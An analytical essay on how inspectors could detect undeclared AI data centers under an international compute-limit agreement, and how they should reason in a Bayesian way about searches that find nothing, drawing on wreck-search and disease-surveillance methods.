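Most proposals for limiting AI training work through hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors can count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out one such proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The agreement would cap the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and inspectors would enforce the cap by tracking chips and checking how their owners use them.

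Much of the research on verification concerns chips that inspectors already know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes taps on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The taps would record a mathematical fingerprint of the data, so that an auditor could later demand the data and check it. Several reports, including one from RAND in 2024, discuss building controls into the chips themselves. Neither approach would reveal an undeclared building full of older chips. Koopmanschap and Barten write in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that if inspectors cannot find such buildings, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

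Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for agreements or ways to verify them. Six, including those from MIRI and the Oxford group, would use satellites to look for hidden sites, and the other two have no method for finding them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous AI comes to need less compute. Inspectors can follow new chips from the few factories that make them, and they can cut the power to a declared building of any size. If they control the new chips well, the search matters mainly when the agreement begins, because hidden sites can't grow afterwards.

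The cap on training compute determines how small a site the searchers must be able to find. MIRI's agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, while two of the other proposals set the limit at 10^27. The table measures sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their performance. It assumes that the chips run at 40% of their peak speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research group's database of AI data centers, gives that peak as about 2 × 10^15 operations per second for each chip.

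| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Time to perform 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3.5 hours | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.5 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 15 days | 40 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 5 months | 400 years |

A search that reliably finds 10 MW sites would be good enough to enforce the higher limit for now, but nearly useless for the lower one, which an evader could break in five months with equipment that fits in a 12-meter container. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the sites an evader needs will shrink.

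### Buildings, cooling and heat

Epoch AI's analysts recognize a data center in satellite images by three features together: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. They can also watch the construction. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which leaves time for many images. An evader could avoid most of this by moving into an old factory that already has a substation.

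Cooling is the most distinctive of the three, but only at large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters and would need cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on a building that small would stand out. A site a tenth of that size can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 H100-equivalents, packaged air conditioners are enough, and 43% of American commercial buildings have them.

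Even a big site can lack the usual visible signs. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that underwater data centers, and others hidden by operators who are good at keeping secrets, would be hard to detect with satellites and similar methods. They also consider secret rooms inside declared data centers, and suggest checking building designs as nuclear inspectors do.

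Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which an infrared camera may detect. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by SynMax, which sells such monitoring, describes a drone flight over a 50 MW data center in Vineland. The rooftop cooling units were installed but uniformly cold, so the building was not yet running. An ordinary photograph could not have shown that. But factories also give off heat, and an evader near a river or the sea could release the heat into the water. A government can also refuse to let drones fly over its territory, whereas satellites need no permission.

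### A steady demand for electricity

A data center's electricity demand stays high and flat through the night, when most commercial buildings use much less. Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and factories that run around the clock show the same pattern. Cryptocurrency mines alone could produce many false alarms, since American energy statisticians have identified 137 in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 MW.

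Legitimate data centers also complicate the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which inspectors could plausibly visit one by one. The same study estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 are larger than 0.1 MW. Inspecting those at ten visits a week would take between 19 and 58 years. These estimates include only buildings already known as data centers, and a hidden 0.1 MW site would look like any of several million mid-sized commercial electricity customers.

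An evader can stay out of the utility's records by generating power on site, although gas turbines and fuel deliveries are visible in other ways. A factory that already uses hundreds of megawatts could also power a hidden computer room without a noticeable change in its bill. Searchers also need the utility's cooperation, and a government hiding a data center can tell its utilities what to report.

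### Chips missing from the books

Searchers can also subtract the chips that owners have declared from the chips that manufacturers have sold. The rest must be broken, in storage, in transit or hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's records to estimate how many chips this method could account for. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to their owners. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder and leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

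The bound is weaker than it looks, because a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown place. A government that wanted to cheat would probably start with chips owned by its own companies. The total is also an estimate, and an error of 5% would amount to another million chips, enough to fill about a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used simulation to estimate how much compute smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all the compute in China, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations provided evidence of nearly 300,000. If the median is right, investigators and reporters had found evidence of a little under half of the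 smuggled compute. Evidence of a shipment seldom reveals where the chips are now.

Future chips may be easier to track. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, suggested requiring foreign buyers to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. A missing proof would then be a lead, though the chip might just have failed. Baker and colleagues would also use records from suppliers of other specialized data center equipment. Front companies and secondhand sales can make both kinds of record less reliable.

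### Staff and intercepted messages

Anyone who helps build or run a hidden data center may talk. The forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that the risk of a leak rises with the number of people who know. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of exposure is then about 39% a year with 500 people and 5% with 50. An operator can reduce that chance further by telling most of the staff that they are working on something else. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because the same threats or patriotism could keep everyone quiet.

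Tips can also be wrong. They may come from rumor, a grudge or a rival's disinformation, or from someone who has seen a secret military computer center that breaks no rule.

Koopmanschap and Barten found that only two of the eight proposals they reviewed include intercepted communications or hacking, and they did not estimate how small a site such methods could find. They note that intelligence agencies may be able to do more than public research suggests. Encrypting a site's communications or cutting its outside connections would leave less to intercept. Ambiguous signals can also send searchers to the wrong place, as the submarine's recordings did in the Air France search.

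An evader might split a large cluster into many small sites and link them over a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers thousands of chips spread across sites too small to require reporting. If inspectors found one such site, its owner could deny wrongdoing. But splitting the cluster gives inspectors more sites to find, and the sites have to exchange data. Suppose 1,000 chips were split among 67 sites, with about 15 chips each. If inspectors had a 0.01 chance of finding each site, independently of the others, they would have a 0.49 chance of finding at least one. They would then need to connect that site to the rest.

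### How much could stay hidden?

The most specific estimate comes from the work behind *Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and monitor each other's data centers. A reader's comment on one of the group's posts quotes the central figure from a supplement on covert projects. If China started diverting chips a year before the deal, and both governments were competent, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% (80% interval) of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation".

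The AI Futures Project calls this modeling its "current best guess" and says that many members of the team had different intuitions. The figure is an amount of compute, so it can't be used directly as the detection probability for a search. "Unambiguous" is also a demanding standard, since the United States might strongly suspect the project long before it had proof. The range may not account for everything that could expose the project. A reply in the same discussion describes the median, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, as the figure before any allowance for detection.

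*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, says the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. If that figure comes from the same interval, it reflects the pessimistic end, but there is still about a 10% chance that more than 1.5% of chips would escape. The post adds that a project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The project would have to stay hidden that long to matter, but this estimate does not cover how likely it is to do so.

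About 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centers that governments could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. This third figure describes where chips are while few owners have a reason to hide them. All three figures come from the same group or people close to it, so their agreement adds little evidence.

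Other researchers are less specific. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect that methods needing no permission, such as satellites, would reveal large sites and unusual patterns in energy use, imports and payments, but would be of limited use against a determined effort to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although sites near the upper end would be hard to conceal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks 28 verification mechanisms, including some for finding covert projects, by an informal assessment of their costs and benefits.

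### Has anyone tested the methods?

A proper trial would use facilities known to the testers but not to the searchers, like the dummies in the woods. The satellite test comes closest. Joshua Clymer published the program in 2025, and Koopmanschap and Barten analyzed its results. The program missed four data centers, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. That sample is very small, since a program with a 50% chance of detecting each one would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

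Nobody had tried to hide these buildings, and Clymer had to know where they were, so the sample probably favors conspicuous ones. A search also depends on how often the program mistakes an ordinary building for a data center. An error rate of one in a thousand would produce a thousand false suspects in a sweep of a million buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis, and that more effort might find smaller sites.

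Epoch AI has tested a different skill, estimating a data center's power from its cooling equipment. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. In others, they were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, but Epoch had adjusted its model using the reference data, which makes this a weaker test. Its analysts once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. In all these cases, they already knew where the data center was.

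Epoch's coverage is not a detection probability either, because its analysts never looked for much of the compute missing from its database. They give priority to large sites and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024. On December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that the database included 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten had reported coverage of 15% of chips, based on earlier data.

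A government could run a better trial on its own territory. It could select data centers from confidential tax and utility records, disguise some of them, and ask a team without access to those records to find them. To support a detection probability of 0.95, the team would have to find all of about 59 data centers, as with the sonar targets. Such trials may exist in secret, but public recommendations suggest that the field is young. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, was still urging intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor other countries' compute and research agencies to set up verification programs.

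### Methods that would fail together

Proposals usually combine several methods. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this helps if the methods are independent, but many are not. Epoch AI learns of most data centers from news, company announcements, social media and other databases, and then examines them with satellite images and permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes such images as additional, independent information on listed sites. That is fair when the images are used to check whether a listed site is real, but a site missing from the list is never examined closely.

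Suppose a hidden site has a 0.5 chance of being on the list, and images, permits and a thermal survey each have a 0.9 chance of exposing a listed site. An analyst who forgets that the site may not be on the list will put the combined detection probability at 0.999, when it is just under 0.5. As with the dead beacon, more surveys of the same sites can't raise it above 0.5.

The host government can also undermine several search methods at once by falsifying permits and electricity records, refusing flights and inspections, and frightening potential informants. A secret room in a declared data center would defeat satellites, heat cameras and electricity records, because everything they picked up could be attributed to the declared chips. A small site also leaves weaker signs of almost every kind, since it needs less power and cooling, and fewer chips and staff.

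Sales records held by foreign chipmakers are harder for the host to alter, at least for imported chips. A satellite sweep of a whole region would also avoid the suspect-list problem, because it wouldn't start from a list. While searching satellite images of an Ohio business park for a Meta data center, Epoch AI's analysts came across two others they had not known about, belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

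## How far should finding no hidden compute lower the probability that it exists?

Wreck searchers know a wreck exists. If they search all the likely places and find nothing, either they missed it or the probability map is wrong, and each further null result makes these failures more likely. Inspectors looking for undeclared compute have a third possible explanation, that there is nothing to find. After many null results, they may be fairly confident that no hidden data center exists but still know very little about whether their sensors would have detected one.

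### From "where is it?" to "is there one?"

Let p be the probability, before the search, that a hidden site exists, and let d be the detection probability. Inspectors can find nothing in two ways. Either the site exists and they miss it, which has probability p × (1 − d), or there is no site, which has probability 1 − p. The total is 1 − p × d, so after a null result

probability that a site exists = p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d).

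Wreck searchers update their maps in the same way, but here the possible locations include "nowhere", meaning that the hidden compute doesn't exist. No search can cover that option, so every null result raises its probability.

If p is 0.2 and d is 0.9, the probability after a null result is 0.02 / 0.82, or 0.024. The null result multiplies the odds that a site exists by 1 − d, so they fall from 1:4 to 1:40. Both inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured either one for hidden compute. The inputs in the examples below are also illustrative unless they come from a named source.

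Epidemiologists already use this formula to decide whether a country is free of a disease. *Combining information from surveys of several species* applies it to a tapeworm that nobody had ever recorded in Sweden, Finland or mainland Norway. The calculation starts with a probability of 0.5 that the parasite was present in 2000, then updates it each year using surveys of five animal species. Someone who thought the lack of recorded cases was good evidence of absence would have started with a much lower probability. Inspectors would face the same choice of starting probability for a country that has never been caught cheating.

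### The floor under repeated searches

The figure of 0.024 depends on a detection probability of 0.9, which might be badly wrong. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that the search would miss the site on every pass, perhaps because the government has falsified the records that inspectors use to decide where to look. The chance of missing an existing site is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the probability that a site exists falls only to 0.085.

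Repeating the search and again finding nothing hardly lowers the probability that hidden compute exists. The table assumes that if the search is not blind, each pass has an independent 0.9 chance of finding the site.

| Null results in a row | Site exists (search cannot be blind) | Site exists (search may be blind) | Search is blind | Search is blind, for a wreck that certainly exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
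| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.085 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Without limit | 0 | 0.070 | 0.35 | 1 |

If b is the probability that the search is blind, the floor is p × b / (1 − p + p × b). In this example, the floor is 0.06 / 0.86, or 0.070. To get below 0.01 from the same starting point, inspectors would need to be at least 96% sure that the search is not blind, however good the sensors are.

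The last two columns show that failed searches reveal much less about the sensor when the target may not exist. Two failed searches for a wreck make it almost certain that something is wrong with the search. For a hidden site, two failures raise the probability that the sensor is blind only from 0.30 to 0.35, because the absence of a site would explain them just as well. Inspectors therefore can't rely on repeated failure to expose a broken method. An intelligence agency that knows from another source that the site exists is in the same position as the wreck searchers, and should strongly suspect the sensors after a single null result.

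In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) study this effect in general and find that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach, however much agreeing evidence accumulates. One of their examples is repeatedly testing whether a number is prime, which matters in cryptography. They calculate that some analyses had underestimated the rate of false negatives by a factor of up to 2^80, or about 10^24.

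### What inspectors can take from the three wrecks

The Scorpion analysts recorded how well the ship had searched each cell, separately from their theories about the sinking. Inspectors could keep a similar record for each region, size and kind of site. The next table shows an example by kind of site, with invented figures and the same total prior of 0.2.

| What might be there | Before the search | Detection probability | After a null result |
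|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built data center | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.003 |
| Converted factory | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.036 |
| Secret room in a declared data center | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| A kind of site nobody has listed | 0.03 | 0 | 0.034 |
| No hidden site | 0.80 | – | 0.896 |

The probability that a hidden site exists falls by half, to about 0.10. If the inspectors had used their highest detection probability, 0.95, for every kind of site, they would have calculated 0.012 instead.

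The fourth row applies the lesson of MH370, where every search depended on assumptions about the flight that may be wrong. Underwater data centers show why it is needed. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), people have proposed them as a way to evade an agreement, but their detectability "has not been seriously investigated". An inspector who had never heard of them would have no row for them, and someone may still think of another design.

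Inspectors also need to be more deliberate than wreck searchers about reserving some probability for kinds of site that aren't on their list. If a site certainly existed, the same null result would raise the probability that it was of an unlisted kind from 0.15 to 0.32, a clear warning that the list was incomplete. Because there may be no site, the probability of an unlisted kind of site rises only from 0.030 to 0.034. If somebody later adds a kind of site to the list, inspectors can use a good record of the search to work out how likely the old sweeps were to have found one.

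Inspectors can learn from the Air France 447 search to estimate the chance of a shared failure and the object's location in one calculation, as Stone and colleagues wished they had done for the beacons. They can also learn to keep raw data, since nobody could go back and listen to what the tugs' hydrophones had picked up near the wreck. For compute, that means storing satellite images and meter readings as well as the conclusion that a building looked ordinary.

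A search of old electricity data can find only what someone decided in advance to record. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studies how such data could reveal small hidden clusters in the United States. In the training jobs Parshall examined, power use rose and fell every 10 to 16 seconds. Most American smart meters record at most once a minute, so inspectors who later looked for that pulse in the old data would not find it. Newer meters and many of the relays that protect power lines can measure it, but the utility would have to set them up to record it or send it on.

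### A different method, or a test

After the first null result in the example with a possibly blind search, the probability that a site exists is 0.085. Another pass with the same sensors that also finds nothing would lower it to 0.071. Suppose the inspectors instead interview technicians and suppliers, which has a 0.5 probability of revealing an existing site whether or not the first search was blind. If they learn nothing, the probability that a site exists falls to 0.044. The interviews are a much weaker method than another pass, but they lower the probability about three times as much because they can reveal a site that the sensors cannot detect.

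The methods have to fail for different reasons, and methods that seem different can still miss the same cluster. Parshall describes how BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, compared the electricity entering its lines with the amounts its customers' meters recorded to find cannabis growers who were stealing power. A typical grower used about as much power as a cluster of 16 H100 chips. The same comparison would expose a cluster that bypasses its meter, and an analysis of bills would expose one whose own bill shows constant, heavy use. Neither would find a cluster that draws power through a larger business's meter.

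Human sources might reveal a hidden data center. Parshall estimates that a cluster of 16 chips needs a hands-on repair about once a year, so a network of 130 such clusters would keep one or two technicians busy full time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews among the sources that could add confidence that no secret data center exists. These sources would also work against a site with its own generator, which grid data can miss. But a government that controls both the utilities and the witnesses could defeat both meter readings and interviews. If the probability of that is 0.1, the two methods together can't lower the probability of a hidden site below 0.024, even if each is otherwise perfect.

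Planted test targets are a more direct way to learn whether a search is blind, and a single one is far better evidence of this than any number of null results. Suppose officials hide a site without telling the inspectors. Half of the 0.3 probability of blindness comes from faults that such a test would expose, such as a bad image classifier, and half from tricks that only a hostile government would use. The inspectors miss the planted site if those faults are present and find it with probability 0.9 otherwise. If they find it, the probability of blindness falls from 0.30 to 0.18, and the floor drops from 0.070 to 0.042. If they miss it, the probability of blindness rises to 0.70.

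Inspectors can use some existing buildings to test their search. A working search should find cryptocurrency mines and other buildings that look suspicious but break no rule. If it finds none, something is probably wrong with it. Finding such buildings shows that the instruments work, as finding the oil drums did for the sonars in the Air France search, but it doesn't show that they would find a disguised site.

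Parshall ran a version of this test by adding the recorded power use of training jobs, modeled as 16-chip clusters, to recordings from the electricity grid and checking whether a program could find the pulse. When he modeled the cluster as wired to one of the grid's three power phases, the program found the pulse in every hour at a building's main meter. When he spread the load evenly over all three phases, the pulse mostly disappeared into the background, but the jump in load when the cluster switched on was still visible at that meter. He concluded, "There is no single probability that 'the grid' detects an island", where an island is one cluster of a distributed training run.

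He first set his alarm thresholds on the same 39 hours of data that he then used to test them. On 202 new hours, they produced false alarms in as many as 121, and he withdrew the figures based on them. A test with a planted target therefore needs fresh data as well as a realistic disguise, and the inspectors have to count their false alarms. The United States has about 200,000 feeder lines, which carry power from substations to customers. If a national search raised one false alarm a day on each line, it would raise about six million a month.

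### The hider moves second

A data center, unlike a wreck, can be hidden by someone who has studied the sensors, so a detection probability measured on ordinary buildings is too high. For example, an evader who reads Parshall's results will spread the electrical load over three phases.

Searching the most probable places first is no longer a sound rule when an evader can anticipate the search. Suppose inspectors can search only one of two regions. Their detection probability is 0.9 in region A and 0.3 in region B, and the locations of known data centers suggest a 0.8 probability that a hidden one would be in A. If the inspectors always search A, an evader who expects this will build in B and never be found, so they can't rely on the 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 chance of detection that these figures imply. They do better to choose at random, picking B three times out of four, which makes the chance of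 detection 0.225 wherever the evader builds. The inspectors should therefore use 0.225 in the existence formula. With a prior of 0.2, a null result then lowers the probability that a site exists only to 0.16, whereas using 0.72 would have lowered it to 0.065.

The prior also depends on the search. Parshall quotes a standard result from the theory of inspections, that a rational actor cheats only if

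probability of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty).

If the penalty is nine times the gain, only someone who expects less than a 0.1 chance of being caught will build a hidden site. A good search with a heavy penalty is therefore reassuring mainly because it deters people from building one. Once inspectors have lowered p for that reason, they can't also use a detection probability of 0.9, since anyone who still built a site must have seen a way around the sensors. With p at 0.2 and d at 0.1, finding nothing would lower the probability of a hidden site only to 0.18. The search itself is more informative if evaders misjudge their chances, or if a government expects so much from advanced AI that it might accept a high risk of being caught.

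Null results also go out of date. The Scorpion was not going to move into a cell that Mizar had already photographed, but an evader can move chips into a building that inspectors have just left, switch them off before a visit, or wait and build later. Chips can't compute while they are in a truck, though, and Parshall points out that a cluster that disappears from the grid and returns a few days later may attract attention.

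Disease surveillance has the same problem, since an infection can arrive after the last survey. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, on the search for polio in Australia, finds that confidence that polio is absent levels off where the risk of new introductions offsets the evidence from new surveys. Suppose each year brings a 0.02 chance of a new hidden site, and each year's search has an independent 0.6 chance of finding any site that exists. After many years without a find, the probability of a hidden site settles at about 0.014 just after each search and rises to about 0.033 before the next. Tight control of new chips would lower these figures by making new sites harder to equip.

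### One site or a hundred?

A wreck search has one target, but an evader can split a cluster into smaller ones. Parshall calculates how this would affect inspectors who visit businesses at random. He starts with clusters of 16 H100 chips, the largest that MIRI's proposed agreement would leave unregistered. Each draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households, and would stand out on its own meter, so he assumes the evader hides each one behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power. The United States has roughly 235,000 sites that use that much power.

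If S clusters are hidden among N possible hosts, and a visit to the right host succeeds with probability v, the number of visits needed for a chance g of finding at least one is

N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] / v.

This holds only if the result is no larger than N, so that the inspectors can reach their goal without visiting any host twice.

The table gives Parshall's results for a training run of 10^26 operations and a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. He assumes the inspectors know the size of the clusters.

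| Size of each cluster (H100 chips) | Clusters needed | Visits a year if v = 1 | Visits a year if v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 128 | 18 | 1,627 | 3,254 |
| 2,048 | 1 | 329 | 1,525 |

All of these figures are far below the about 30,000 inspections the American workplace safety agency carries out each year. Splitting the run gives the evader many more places to hide, but the inspectors need to find only one of the 131 clusters. A run ten times as large would need 1,313 of the smallest clusters, so the number of visits for clusters of that size falls to 267 a year.

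Halving v doubles the number of visits in the first two rows but more than quadruples it in the last, where the formula no longer holds. With a single cluster and v = 0.5, visiting every host once would not be enough. The inspectors would have to revisit hosts, and a second visit adds less than the first.

The values of v are assumptions. Parshall writes that "nothing in this paper measures d", the chance that a single visit succeeds. He also treats visits as independent, but warns that an island hidden well from one inspector is probably hidden well from the next.

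For a split run, that warning applies to visits to different sites as well as to repeat visits to the same one. If the evader disguises all 131 clusters in the same way, and there is a 0.5 probability that the disguise fools every inspector, the chance of finding at least one cluster can't exceed 0.5. Inspectors can raise that limit by learning to see through the disguise, but not by doubling the number of visits. Even a 0.1 probability that the disguise fools every inspector limits the chance to 0.9, which is below the goal of 95%.

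When hidden compute can be split among several sites, finding one cluster makes it more likely that there are others, whereas finding a wreck ends the search. It also shows inspectors what a disguised cluster looks like, so they can recheck their raw data for similar ones. Keeping good records and allowing for the possibility that several searches failed for the same reason are therefore more valuable here than in a wreck search, and inspectors should not treat areas they have already searched as permanently cleared.

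### Useful discipline or false precision?

It is debatable whether anyone should put numbers on this at all. The next table shows how much the answer depends on inputs that nobody can measure well. Each entry is the probability that a site exists after one search finds nothing, assuming that a search that is not blind has a 0.9 probability of detecting an existing site.

| Prior probability of a site | Search cannot be blind | Blind with probability 0.1 | Blind with probability 0.3 |
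|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| 0.20 | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.085 |
| 0.50 | 0.091 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

A reasonable person could defend almost any figure in this table, and the highest is about 50 times the lowest. Supporters of the agreement can therefore choose low figures and opponents high ones.

Welsh, who commented on the Air France analysis, makes a general version of this objection. He points out that a Bayesian computation always produces numbers, and that analysts have to convince themselves the numbers are meaningful before using them. He also wants them to know when the prior is so influential that the result essentially repeats it. Questions about whether something exists are very exposed to this problem. If a search might be unable to detect its target, finding nothing doesn't show whether the target is absent or the search missed it, so the answer depends mostly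 on what the analysts believed beforehand.

Published estimates can also look more certain than their makers think they are. The AI Futures Project produced the 98.5% figure that Astral Codex Ten reported, but it writes in *additional research for plan a* that it still has "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and that further work could significantly improve the analysis.

Numbers are useful because inspectors and governments will reach a conclusion anyway, and without numbers they can make mistakes that nobody notices. For example, the last eight of ten empty sweeps may add almost nothing, and this holds in every row of the table if the search might be blind, yet an official will naturally feel safer after ten than after two. The calculation also shows where more work would help. In the middle row, reducing the probability of blindness from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the result from 0.085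 to 0.045, which is lower than any number of repeated sweeps could bring it. These comparisons depend much less on the exact inputs than the final probability does.

People who disagree about p can also agree on how much finding nothing should change their odds. If there is a 0.3 probability that the search is blind to hidden compute, and a 0.9 probability of detection otherwise, finding nothing multiplies everyone's odds by 0.37. An optimist who starts at a probability of 0.05 ends at 0.019, and a pessimist who starts at 0.5 ends at 0.27. The factor still depends on a judgment about the probability of blindness, but not on how likely the other government is to cheat.

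The critics are right that a single final probability would look like a measurement when it is mostly opinion. That is a reason to publish ranges, along with the factor by which finding nothing lowers the odds, rather than to go back to calling a search "thorough". The numbers are much more useful for choosing the next inspection than for certifying that a country has no hidden compute.

### How to report a null result

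A report should begin with the size of site that the search could have found. "No undeclared data centers" is a much larger claim than "no undeclared data centers above 10 megawatts". A study of Danish dairy herds, *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea*, makes this distinction by calculating both the probability that fewer than 0.2% of herds are infected and the probability of practical freedom from the disease, for which the limit is 0.02%. The right limit depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, which tests the method on polio in Nigeria, uses a deliberately low limit because declaring elimination too early would do serious harm.

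Inspectors should also list the places they did not search. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants*, a survey for a sheep and goat disease in Georgia and Armenia, left the unsampled areas out of its calculation and limited its conclusions to the areas it sampled.

The International Atomic Energy Agency does not report that undeclared facilities are absent in states that have accepted only the basic agreement on nuclear inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that this agreement gives the agency very limited means of checking a suspicion about a hidden facility. The agency has good reason to be careful because, according to the same paper, the inspection system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. However, the weapons programs behind those undeclared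 facilities all ended or came to light before they produced a weapon.

For the places inspectors searched, the report should give the detection probability as a range and include its source, since a figure from blind trials on disguised sites is more trustworthy than an expert's guess. Epoch AI similarly publishes a wide interval with its estimate of how much compute its database covers. The report should give the probability of a shared failure separately, so that readers don't mistake ten passes with one method for ten independent searches. It should also count the leads that inspectors dismissed without a visit, because each could be a miss, and give a date after which the result no longer holds.

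With invented figures, such a report might say that between January and June, inspectors looked for sites above 10 megawatts in regions where they thought 80% of any hidden sites would be. Trials with disguised sites supported a detection probability of 0.7 to 0.9. The inspectors put the chance that falsified records had defeated every method at between 0.1 and 0.3. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that a single hidden site exists by between 0.35 and 0.61. A reader who started with a probability of 0.2 would lower it to between 0.08 and 0.13.

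An intelligence agency might have better information than the inspectors but be unwilling to publish it. Other governments would then have no detection probability to put into the formula, and could only decide how far to trust the agency.
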